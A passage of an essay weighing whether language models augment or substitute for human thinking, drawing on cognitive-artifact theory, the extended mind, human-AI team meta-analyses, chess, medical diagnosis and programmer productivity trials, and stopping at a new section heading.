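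Comparing language models to e-bikes keeps more of the original metaphor. The programmer Willison (2023) suggested "electric bicycles for the mind" a few months before Nadella's speech. He thought language models speed up a person's natural abilities, take some learning, give a boost that some people regard as cheating, and are dangerous for the careless. Greg Wilson, a software engineer and teacher (not the Wilson who wrote the 1973 article), later made the same comparison. In *If a computer is a bicycle for the mind*, Belshaw approvingly quotes Wilson's point that e-bikes let many people cover distances and climb hills that they couldn't before. Belshaw adds that language models have enabled him to make things he otherwise wouldn't have.

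On this view the rider still steers, has to learn, and sits on a machine built for a human body, and only part of the first claim is lost. How much is lost depends on the e-bike. On some, the motor helps only while the rider is pedaling. Others have a throttle, so the rider need not pedal at all. A language model is like an e-bike with a throttle, because it will write an essay for someone who has not thought about the subject. The e-bike comparison is therefore fair only for people who choose to keep doing some of the thinking themselves.

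Greg Wilson also considered the other people on the road, whom Jobs had ignored. He called e-bikes a menace to pedestrians and ordinary cyclists, and said they had given companies another way to weaken local businesses. Neighborhood restaurant owners know that cheap delivery is slowly putting them out of business, but they would close sooner without it. The four claims don't cover this kind of harm because they are all about the rider.

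Watters, in *Derailleur of the Mind*, welcomes that part of the comparison but objects to its underlying goal. In his earliest versions, Jobs promised that the personal computer would do as much for individuals as big computers had done for corporations. Watters concludes that the goal was still efficiency and productivity, and that Apple brought "the ideology of optimization" from the job into the home. She would presumably object to even a perfect bicycle. The chart supports her because it measures only efficiency. Apple's advertisements support her only in part, since they promised help with household accounts and family investments, but also with children's education, along with plenty of games. Jobs did not repeat the bicycle's other benefits listed in the 1973 article: it was good for health, polluted little and needed so few resources that poor countries could afford it.

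Nadella returned to the subject in his post "Looking Ahead to 2026", which Storyboard18's *Satya Nadella flags model overhang risk in 2026* (2025) covered on 31 December 2025. He asked for a new concept that "evolves" the bicycle, so that people always think of AI as "a scaffolding for human potential vs a substitute" (quoted in Reece, 2026). He added that what matters is how people apply a model, not how powerful it is. This is almost the reverse of the steam engine comparison. Scaffolding does no building and makes no decisions, so the new metaphor restores the first two claims. It also restores the third if people have to learn to use the model overhang. Only the fourth is doubtful, because builders fit scaffolding to the wall more than to the people standing on it.

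But scaffolding is temporary, and teachers use the word for help that they withdraw as a pupil improves. Nadella did not say when the AI would be withdrawn, and Microsoft sells it by subscription. In the same post he called AI models "cognitive amplifier tools", according to eWeek's *Embrace AI as ‘Cognitive Amplifier’ Urges Microsoft CEO* (2026), and people do not usually expect to give up an amplifier. He was also recommending a way to think about AI rather than showing that people use it that way. A firm could call a language model scaffolding whether it used the model to train junior analysts or to avoid hiring them.

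## How to tell a tool from a substitute for thinking

Nadella wanted people to treat AI as scaffolding rather than a substitute, but the two can be hard to tell apart because in both cases a person types a request and a model produces text. Psychologists and philosophers had the same difficulty with older tools, and some of the distinctions they drew also apply to language models.

### The abacus and the calculator

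David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, divided thinking tools into two kinds in the Nautilus article *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016). He took the term "cognitive artifact" from design researcher Donald Norman, who used it for objects that store, display or process information for people. A map and a to-do list are cognitive artifacts, but a spade is not.

People learn from the artifacts that Krakauer called complementary, which he compared to teachers and coaches. Someone who practices on an abacus for long enough can move imaginary beads instead, and mapmakers come to know their maps by heart. He compared competitive artifacts, such as mechanical calculators, GPS navigation and the machine-learning systems inside apps, to serfs. These also increase what people can do, but without them "we are no better than when we started".

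The philosopher John Danaher tightened these definitions in a 2016 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He calls an artifact complementary if it helps people do a mental task and if, once they have mastered it, they can do the task about as well with a mental version of the artifact. He calls it competitive if it helps only while they have it and leaves them no better, or possibly worse, at the task without it.

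Danaher suspected that real tools lie on a spectrum, and he had trouble placing his own notepad. He thinks much better with pen and paper than in his head, and practice has not given him a mental notepad. Under the strict definitions, that makes the notepad competitive. But he still does all the thinking himself, so he put the notepad in a separate class, "truly complementary".

Krakauer's examples are also less clear than they look. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. GPS fits his description better. In one study the paper cites, habitual users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, although such a study cannot prove GPS was the cause.

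Calculators may do better partly because teachers choose what students do with them. Miłkowski, in *Cognitive Artifacts and Their Virtues in Scientific Practice*, notes that satellite navigation might replace an ordinary driver's sense of direction, while archaeologists could adapt the same system for research by adding to its maps. So it is safer to call a particular use complementary or competitive than to label the tool itself. This matters especially for language models because people use them in many ways.

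### With the tool and after it

In *Partners in Cognition* (1991), the education researchers Salomon, Perkins and Globerson sorted the effects of tools, rather than the tools themselves, into two kinds. Effects with a tool are what people achieve while using it, and effects of a tool are what they can do afterwards without it. The article gives the example of an expert who calculates better with an abacus and may also calculate better once it is gone. A metronome may help a pianist keep time while it is ticking, whether or not the pianist keeps better time afterwards.

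Salomon and colleagues also wrote that an observer can judge a person who works with a smart machine by the results the two produce together or by the thinking the person contributes. Judged by results, a novice doctor who types symptoms into an excellent diagnostic program does very well, even if the doctor could not diagnose anything alone.

They wanted educators to care about the person's contribution as well. They argued that smart machines were still far less common than pencil and paper, and that even if this changed, people would face some questions without a machine's help, such as what readers would think of an argument. This reasoning is dated, since many people who write can now ask a language model what readers will think.

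*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive offloading as using outside supports to reduce the mental work a person would otherwise do. Writing a shopping list is offloading, and so is having a language model write a eulogy. Offloading becomes substitution when the tool does thinking that the person would otherwise have done and learned from. People learn little from memorizing a shopping list, but writing a eulogy may help them find out what they thought of the person who died.

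### Removal, direction and comprehension

These distinctions suggest three tests for any use of a tool.

The removal test is to take the tool away and see what the person can do. The result depends on whether the person is compared with their own earlier performance or with someone who worked without the tool. Suppose a clerk can add 20 columns of figures in an hour by hand and 60 with a machine, and loses the machine after a year. If the clerk now adds 28 columns by hand, using the machine has taught the clerk something. If the clerk adds 20, the skill is unchanged, and if the clerk adds 14, it has decayed. But a colleague who spent the year adding by hand might have reached 25. A clerk who still adds 20 would then be 5 columns behind the colleague, so someone who says the machine did no harm may be right on the first comparison and wrong on the second.

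For the direction test, an observer finds out who chooses the steps and who checks them. Choosing and checking steps is Engelbart's executive capability, and giving some of it up can be sensible. Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, points out that people assembling a new stereo do best to follow the instructions, and that managers learn to leave decisions to capable subordinates. People also write laws and contracts partly to give up certain choices. Perkins was more worried about students who never get the choices back. Schools choose nearly every problem for them, and teachers are then puzzled when students don't notice problems outside school that they could solve.

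The comprehension test is whether the person understands enough to make the key decision. Engelbart assumed that whoever solves a problem has this understanding, but he did not say how much is enough. Perkins's work suggests an answer. He thought it usually makes no difference whether knowledge is in someone's head or in a notebook, as long as the person can get at it easily. A student with well-organized notes on the Norman Conquest has, in a sense, learned what is in them.

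But he made an exception for what he called higher-order knowledge, which includes how people in a field solve problems and what they accept as a good reason. People use this knowledge constantly, in meetings and while washing the dishes, and it is compact enough to remember. On this view, an engineer can look up the strength of steel but has to know what makes a bridge safe. Someone who passes the comprehension test should be able to explain why an answer is right and what would change it.

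### A memo about delivery vans

Suppose a manager has to recommend whether her company should keep its three delivery vans or hire a courier. She gives a language model last year's delivery records and asks for a two-page memo with a recommendation. The model chooses the considerations, puts them in order and recommends the courier. It has done the planning, developing and composing, which are three of the five parts in Engelbart's memo example. She reads the memo, thinks it sounds right and sends it to the director.

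Now suppose she spends an afternoon writing the memo herself and uses the model only to criticize it. She learns from the criticism that she counted fuel and repairs but not the hours drivers spend waiting to load. She checks the records, finds that the waiting time matters, and rewrites a paragraph. She ignores the model's suggestion of electric vans because the lease on the current vans has two years left.

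The table compares these two uses with an abacus, a car's GPS, and a secretary who keeps a manager's diary and drafts routine letters.

| | Removal: what can the person do without it? | Direction: who chooses and checks the steps? | Comprehension: does the person understand enough to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus | An expert can calculate mentally | The user moves every bead | Yes, though some users may know the moves without knowing why they work |
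| GPS | Probably no more than before, and perhaps less | The driver chooses the destination and the device chooses the turns | Enough to decide where to go, but often not enough to judge the route |
| Secretary | The manager can still make decisions, but may miss appointments | The manager sets the tasks and the secretary chooses most of the steps | Yes, if the manager reads the letters |
| Model that writes the memo | She has gained no practice in writing one | She chooses the subject and the model chooses the arguments | Only if she works through the reasoning herself |
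| Model that criticizes the memo | She has practiced writing a whole memo | She writes and decides what to change, but the model chooses which faults to raise | Yes, if she thinks about each criticism |

The manager would do no better on these tests if a secretary wrote the memo about the vans and she signed it without thinking. Managers could let other people think for them long before computers existed. But an able secretary costs a salary and may ask awkward questions, so few people could do this often.

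Suppose the director asked whether the courier would still be cheaper if the company lost its largest customer. The manager who wrote her own memo would probably have some idea, because she had to work out which costs depend on the number of deliveries. The manager who used a model might have to ask it. She could have avoided this by studying the memo's reasoning for twenty minutes before she sent it, so using a model to write the memo does not by itself determine whether she passes the comprehension test.

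### When the tests disagree

Danaher's notepad fails the removal test but passes the other two, because he chooses every word he writes on it and understands the result. Engelbart's system, NLS, would probably fail the removal test too, since an expert who lost it would lose a fast way to rearrange ideas. If removal were the only test, almost any tool people rely on would count as a substitute for thinking.

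Perkins reports that timed practice in basic sums removes a serious obstacle for some children who are slow at arithmetic. In a drill program, the computer can choose every problem and decide when to move on, yet the child can still do the sums after the computer is off. A good human tutor may also control most of a lesson while the student feels in charge.

An experienced manager who has written twenty memos about delivery costs may have a language model write the next one. She fails most of the direction test because the arguments come from the model, but she passes the comprehension test because she sees at once that the draft omits the waiting time. She also passes the removal test for now, though perhaps not after several years of working this way.

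People can also direct a tool without understanding what it does. Someone supervising an agent may approve most of the steps it proposes, reject a few, and still have only a vague idea of the problem at the end. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) describes hours spent asking AI systems for explanations and comparisons while working on a thesis. Adhikari had a vivid feeling of having researched something but could not explain it alone. Adhikari calls one version of this the "manager-junior illusion", in which directing an AI assistant feels like doing intellectual work. At the extreme, the person does only what the machine cannot, as Licklider feared would happen with automation.

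It can also be unclear whether the person or the tool chose a step. A writer who begins a sentence and accepts a language model's ending may sincerely mean the whole sentence without having thought of the second half. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for this hybrid kind of creation, which a person neither fully intends from within nor simply extends with an outside aid.

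Which test is most useful depends on the purpose. A tourist with a GPS device only needs to arrive. A student needs to pass the removal test, because each exercise is meant to prepare the student for the next one. Someone responsible for a decision needs to pass the comprehension test, which is also the closest to Engelbart's definition of augmentation. The direction test is often the easiest to apply, because a record of the conversation shows who proposed what, but on its own it reveals the least about what the person has gained.

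None of the tests covers everything people care about. A man who writes well and knows what he wants to say might still have a model write a letter of condolence. He would lose no ability or understanding, but his friend may feel cheated. Danaher credits the philosopher Evan Selinger with the general point that some activities are valuable because a person is consciously doing them.

### The argument that language models replace thinking

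The worry about language models usually depends on an argument like this:

1. A person comes to understand a problem by doing the steps of working on it, such as deciding what matters and finding out what does not fit.
2. When a person gives the problem to a language model, the model does those steps.
3. So the person does not come to understand the problem.

The conclusion does not follow, because even if doing the steps builds understanding, something else might build it too. Similarly, a person who did not walk to the station might have taken a bus. The argument needs a stronger first premise, that people come to understand a problem only, or at least mainly, by doing the steps themselves.

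This stronger premise is the empirical one that matters because it is a general claim about how people learn, which experiments could show to be false. The second premise is also factual, but it describes a particular use, so anyone can check it by looking at what the person and the model did. Cash and colleagues give the example of a student with a math problem, who might have an AI system submit the answer, read through its solution, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only for a hint about how to begin. The second premise is completely true if the system submits the answer and mostly false if the student asks only for a hint.

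Good evidence supports a modest version of the first premise. Cash and colleagues conclude from long-standing research that people acquire and keep skills through practice, so someone who offloads all the practice will almost certainly learn less. But they also cite early evidence that people can improve by getting feedback from an AI system or by studying its output as an example to imitate. In the second case, the person can still learn something even though the model has done the steps. Practice is therefore not the only way to learn a skill, though it may be the main way to learn many skills.

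Doing the steps is not always enough, either. Salomon and colleagues describe students using a program to map how concepts relate. Some thought hard about each link, while others could fill the screen and connect the concepts at random. A 1988 doctoral thesis by Rachel Mintz found that students' reported effort was related to how much they learned from an interactive ecosystem simulation. With a non-interactive version, their initial ability predicted the results better.

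These findings suggest that people learn from the attention they give to a problem, and that doing the steps helps mostly because it is hard to do them without paying attention. If so, the manager could learn much from a memo she did not write by predicting its recommendation before reading it, or by looking for the figure the recommendation depends on. But nothing would make her do either, whereas writing the memo herself would force her to decide what to put in the second paragraph.

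The premise also covers understanding, but much of the evidence is about skills. Someone can understand why a courier is cheaper without getting better at writing memos. Experiments that remove a model and then test a skill have their own difficulties, and they provide only indirect evidence of whether people understood the problems they solved with the model.

### Plato and writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. The king replies that people who trust in writing will stop practicing their memory. He says they will read many things without instruction and have, in the translation Danaher quotes, "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom".

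This story does not refute either premise of the argument about models, though people often use it to show that complaints about new tools are foolish. Writing did far more good than harm, and perhaps language models will too, but the king may have been right about memory. Cash and colleagues cite considerable evidence that people who can store information on a computer while learning it are less likely to recall it later, partly because they make less effort. Margondai and colleagues note, however, that parts of one famous experiment on this subject have repeatedly failed to replicate. The king was wrong to think that this loss would outweigh what people gained from books.

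The comparison with writing therefore works best against the argument that people will be worse off simply because they will lose an ability. Danaher makes this objection to Krakauer but does not think it settles much, because one good outcome does not guarantee another. Writers also still had to compose their own thoughts. Margondai and colleagues suggest that language models might break with earlier tools because they take over composition as well as storage and calculation. They call this a hypothesis with early, limited support. The king's second complaint, about people who only seem wise, may apply better to someone who sends out a memo written by a model than it did to readers.

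### Otto's notebook

A more radical objection is that the model's steps might be the person's own. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking does not have to happen inside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, where players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that this should count as thinking if the same process inside the head would.

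Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. His counterpart in the example, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. Four features of the case support this:

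- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They were unsure whether the fourth was necessary.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, the removal test is less decisive than it looks. Taking away Otto's notebook makes him less capable, but so would removing part of Inga's brain, and nobody would conclude that she hadn't been thinking with it. For them, what matters is whether the resource is reliably available when the person needs it. They do accept that the abilities people carry everywhere are interesting in their own right, so the removal test still has some use.

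A language model can meet the first two conditions for someone who uses it all day, but the third, automatic acceptance, is harder to meet. Margondai and colleagues point out that a user ought not to accept a model's output automatically, because it may be confidently wrong, so a model used well is something a person consults rather than part of that person's mind. Oddly, this means that a manager who believes everything the model writes comes closer to having an extended mind than one who checks every figure. The fourth condition also fails when the model writes a new memo, because the user has never seen its arguments before, whereas Otto wrote the museum's address in his notebook himself.

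Clark has since applied these ideas to language models. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, gave a model access to 58 of Clark's publications so that it could look up relevant passages before answering questions about his philosophy. They concluded that the model and its library did not together form an extended thinking system. This leaves open the separate question of whether a model can be part of its user's mind.

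A person can accept the extended mind and still worry about substitution. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) start from extended cognition and argue that generative AI risks making students think less. An address works equally well in a notebook or in memory, but Perkins's reasons for keeping higher-order knowledge in the person still apply. Even if the reasoning about the vans is in the manager's extended mind, she has to decide whether to trust it, and for that she needs some understanding that did not come from the same model.

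### Where the freed effort goes

Another reply is that people may understand less of what they hand over, but they use the time for something better. In Danaher's example, a person with a to-do list has to write it, keep it and look at it instead of searching their memory. Norman thought that artifacts change what the mind has to do, rather than simply strengthening or replacing it. After writing spread, people could spend less effort preserving information and more using it.

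Salomon and colleagues describe a good example, STELLA, a program students use to build mathematical models of economies, ecosystems or transport systems. The students enter the variables and decide how they affect one another. The program keeps track of everything, so even beginners can test unlikely ideas and think about how the parts of a system fit together. The studies of classroom calculators also support this reply, since students who did less arithmetic by hand ended up better at solving problems.

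But people don't automatically shift their effort to higher-level work. When schools introduced word processors, which made it easy to reorganize an essay, students mainly corrected their spelling and grammar. If they had a new idea, they often added it at the end. They rewrote more thoroughly when a teacher or the program suggested changes to the structure. Perkins calls the belief that people will automatically make good use of any tool within reach the "fingertip effect", and thinks the evidence is against it.

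The reply also holds only if some higher-level work is left for people to do. A calculator cannot decide which sum to do, so the student who uses one still has to. A language model can choose the sum, do it and explain why it matters, so a person who moves on to higher-level work may find that the model can do that too. Danaher worries that if machines become better than people at every kind of thinking, people may end up like flightless birds on an island that has had no predators so far.

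For now, the manager who saves an afternoon on her memo still has plenty to find out. She could spend the time asking the model for more memos, or she could ride with one of the drivers and learn why so many deliveries fail, which might teach her more about the problem than writing the memo herself would have.

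## Whether a person working with a model does better than either alone

A manager who rides with her drivers and learns why deliveries fail can give a language model information that isn't in the company's records. If she uses the model to write a memo about the company's vans, the memo should be better than one she writes alone. But it may not be better than one the model writes without her, because she might also lead the model to drop a sound recommendation. Engelbart only had to argue that a person with a computer would do better than a person without one, because no computer in 1962 could have written the memo alone.

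Comparing a person using a model with a person working alone is enough where a person has to be involved anyway, for instance because the law requires a doctor to sign a prescription. Anyone deciding whether to involve a person at all also needs to know whether the pair does better than the model alone. That requires scoring the person, the model and the two together on the same task.

### Chess after Deep Blue

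Chess players could make all these comparisons early because games produce clear winners. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match in which both players could consult computers. Kasparov recalled in a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. The computers cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation, so they helped the weaker player more.

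In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. According to Kasparov, people with computers beat even the strongest machines playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three computers at once and were very good at getting them to analyze the right positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process, or what Engelbart called methodology, could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

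People still quote this result, but it did not last. Chess programs kept improving, while the people working with them improved much less. During the 2010s programs playing alone caught up with the teams, and by the end of the decade a grandmaster who overruled a leading program was far more likely to make a mistake than to correct one. No single match marks the change. Licklider had guessed that people and machines might work together usefully for fifteen years, which was roughly right for chess.

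In correspondence chess, players may consult programs for days before each move, and nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. The players may no longer add anything to the programs, or chess may be a draw when both sides play well, in which case even an excellent human partner could not turn a draw into a win. But a player with a program still easily beats a player without one, which is why tournament officials check players for phones.

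### Two meta-analyses

Chess is a narrow case, with fixed rules and an opponent. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments on many other tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used a measure called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for small samples. If scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

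On average, pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, or 6.4 points on that test. Vaccaro and colleagues call this "human augmentation", but they mean only a better score, whereas Engelbart also wanted people to understand more. The pairs scored 0.23 lower, on average, than the better of the person and the AI working alone. If only the score mattered, it would have been better to use that one alone.

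The result depended on the task. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27. When they had to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19. The second figure rests on only 34 comparisons, and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so there may have been no gain. But the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks combine work that needs a person's insight with routine details that a machine can fill in.

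The result depended even more on which partner was stronger. When the person was better alone, the pair outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54.

Most of these systems were older kinds of AI that classify or predict. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. This time AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers from 420 papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

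| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind the second row | 370 | 171 |

The pattern hardly changed, although almost none of the studies were the same. Only 54 of the roughly 450 experiments in the new analysis tested the AI by itself, so most researchers who study people working with generative AI don't find out whether the person helped. Gains over the person alone tended to be larger in smaller experiments, so the 0.53 may be too high.

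Comparing the pair with whichever partner scored higher is slightly unfair, because the higher score can be partly luck. If a person and a model are equally good at a task but happen to score 68 and 73, the pair has to beat 73. This probably explains some of the shortfall, but it cannot easily explain why the pair did well when the person was stronger and badly when the AI was.

### Overruling a model that is right

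A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone by overruling it when it is right. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its view and a person made the final decision. The person can improve on the AI only by rejecting some of its wrong answers, and will usually reject some of its right answers too.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right, while Ann gets 600 right on her own. She then reviews the model's answers and changes the ones she disagrees with. If she changes 10% of its 800 right answers, 80 become wrong. If she also changes 25% of its 200 wrong answers, 50 become right. Together they get 770 right, which is 170 more than Ann would alone but 30 fewer than the model would.

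Ben knows the subject better. He overrules only 4% of the model's right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. That loses 32 right answers and gains 80, so the pair gets 848 right. Then a new model arrives that gets 950 right, and Ben keeps working as before.

| | Model alone | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers rescued | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann with the older model | 800 | 80 | 50 | 770 |
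| Ben with the older model | 800 | 32 | 80 | 848 |
| Ben with the newer model | 950 | 38 | 20 | 932 |

Ben is no worse at his job, and his results have improved, but he now makes the model's results worse. In general, if a model is right a share *a* of the time, a person who overrules a share *r* of its right answers and catches a share *c* of its wrong ones improves on it only if

c / r > a / (1 − a).

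For a model that is right 80% of the time, the person has to be more than 4 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. The figure is 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. This is probably what happened to the grandmasters. In practice, *c* and *r* would change as well. People might trust a better model more and overrule it less, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

Someone who accepts every answer a model gives does exactly as well as the model alone and lets all of its mistakes through. People can also make the opposite error and reject answers that are correct. Advice to "trust AI less" or "trust it more" therefore helps only if a particular person makes one of these errors much more often than the other.

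Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people working with an AI did better than either alone on one task but not on another, although the design and the AI's accuracy were the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the pairs 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the pairs 90%. In every hundred bird pictures, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. In every hundred reviews, they must have replaced at least 4 of the AI's right answers with wrong ones, and more if they corrected any mistakes.

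Their hypothesis is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, since someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little to go on when deciding whether the AI is wrong.

One proposed remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review that begins with Licklider and Engelbart, Tong (2026) argues that explanations help a person and an AI build a shared understanding of the task and of what each is good at. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 one, pairs gained more over people alone when the AI explained its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the later result as a lead for further experiments. An explanation helps people choose between answers only if it is less convincing when the answer is wrong, and language models can defend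 wrong answers fluently.

Dividing the work looks more promising. If the person and the AI do different parts of a task, the person has fewer chances to overrule a right answer. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work this way in advance, which is too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better against both the person alone and the better partner, but this could be because researchers divide the work mainly in tasks that suit it.

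### Doctors and a diagnostic system

Medicine is an obvious place to look for a person and a model that work well together, since doctors have years of training and will probably stay responsible for patients. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests to order. The evaluation used 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, turned into simulations in which the doctor or the AI has to ask for each piece of information.

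The AI was right in 83% of cases. General physicians were right in 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to Park's Korean-language article *Better Than a Doctor* (2026). On emergency department cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. The test was harder for the physicians than hospital work would be, because specialists or teams usually handle cases like the ones in the journal. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, was even harder because physicians could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

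Ordinary reference works augmented the doctors, at least as measured by their scores, which rose from 22% to 36%. But the reported results include no score for doctors working with the AI, so they don't show whether a doctor would raise or lower its 83%. By the formula above, a doctor would have to be almost five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to reject a right one just to match the AI's score. A doctor who rejected a tenth of the right diagnoses, for example, would have to replace about half of the wrong ones with the correct disease.

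An older trial did make all three comparisons. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors some difficult cases and let half of them also use GPT-4, which is now long outdated. The doctors with the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it gained little from a tool that could do much better than they did. Part of the gap may come from a lack of training in Engelbart's sense, because the researchers had written a careful prompt for the model while the doctors had to work out their own.

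EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. The company has begun a study involving real patients with Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. The study would be more useful if it also compared the AI alone with doctors who see the AI's diagnosis.

### Programmers who felt faster

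A person working with a model usually does better than the person alone, but one careful trial found that the pair did worse. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one.

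The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine learning researchers were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

The programmers could ignore the AI on any task where they thought it would not help. If they had judged this well, allowing AI could hardly have slowed them much. This looks like another case of misplaced reliance, where the mistake was to consult the model at all. Engelbart had trusted his own programmers to make the same kind of judgment.

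The finding is narrow because Becker and colleagues chose people who knew their projects extremely well and had the least to gain from help, and tested them with tools from early 2025. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 57 programmers and newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten who had also taken part in the first experiment and 4% less for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

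METR considers even these figures unreliable, because so many programmers now refuse to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks that they did not want to do unaided. One avoided any job that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, so the jobs likely to show a large gain were left out. Another compared working the old way to walking across a city when used to taking an Uber. Some left an agent running while they did something else, and could not say how long the task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured but cannot tell by how much.

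Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the earlier one. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates for the value of their work, which they thought had increased by 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025, when that trial was under way. They may have been right, since they were not the programmers in the trial and did different work, but those programmers were just as sure.

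### What the person still adds

In most of these tests, the goal is fixed and someone else knows the right answer. On many real jobs, the model still needs a person. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs, and none met the group's standard for employees, so an employee who fixes a model's draft there is still contributing to the result.

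People may also be better than models at judging which work is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals that a model had written. From the ratings, they built 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal, then tested whether models would choose the same one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, while another researcher would choose it an estimated 77% of the time.

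A score of 60% on only 92 pairs is weak evidence that the model could judge the proposals at all. It means getting about 55 right, and guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in 25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

But the test measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which project would turn out well. Their agreement with one another was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only their strong preferences. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model did little thinking and could not search the web.

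Models have done better than people on other tests of research judgment. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on designing experiments, and the best model did better than the experts. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. If this holds more widely, it would be sensible for the person to choose the question, let the model design the study, and be slow to overrule the design.

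Chess suggests that such a division may not last. Cramton and Stephen won by knowing which positions deserved a closer look, and programs later became better at that too. But the rules of chess define winning, whereas a manager has to decide whether she cares more about cost, reliability or keeping three drivers in work. A model can advise her, but it can't look up the answer. It also has only the information that someone has given it or recorded, so what she learned from riding in the van may be more useful than her checking its arithmetic. An experiment that scored her memo on vans and couriers would not count her discovery that the company had been promising deliveries at hours when nobody was home.

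## What people can do after the model is taken away

An experiment that scores the manager's memo also doesn't measure what she learned by writing it. To measure that, researchers have to test her without the model. They have run tests like this with schoolchildren, programmers, doctors and people paid a few dollars to solve fractions online. Some did worse than others who had never used AI, and some did better.

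The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes two ways AI could harm a person's abilities: deskilling, when an expert stops practicing and gets worse, and never-skilling, when a novice never becomes good. Never-skilling is harder to notice because novices who depend on AI may still improve, only less than they would have without it.

### Practicing with the answers at hand

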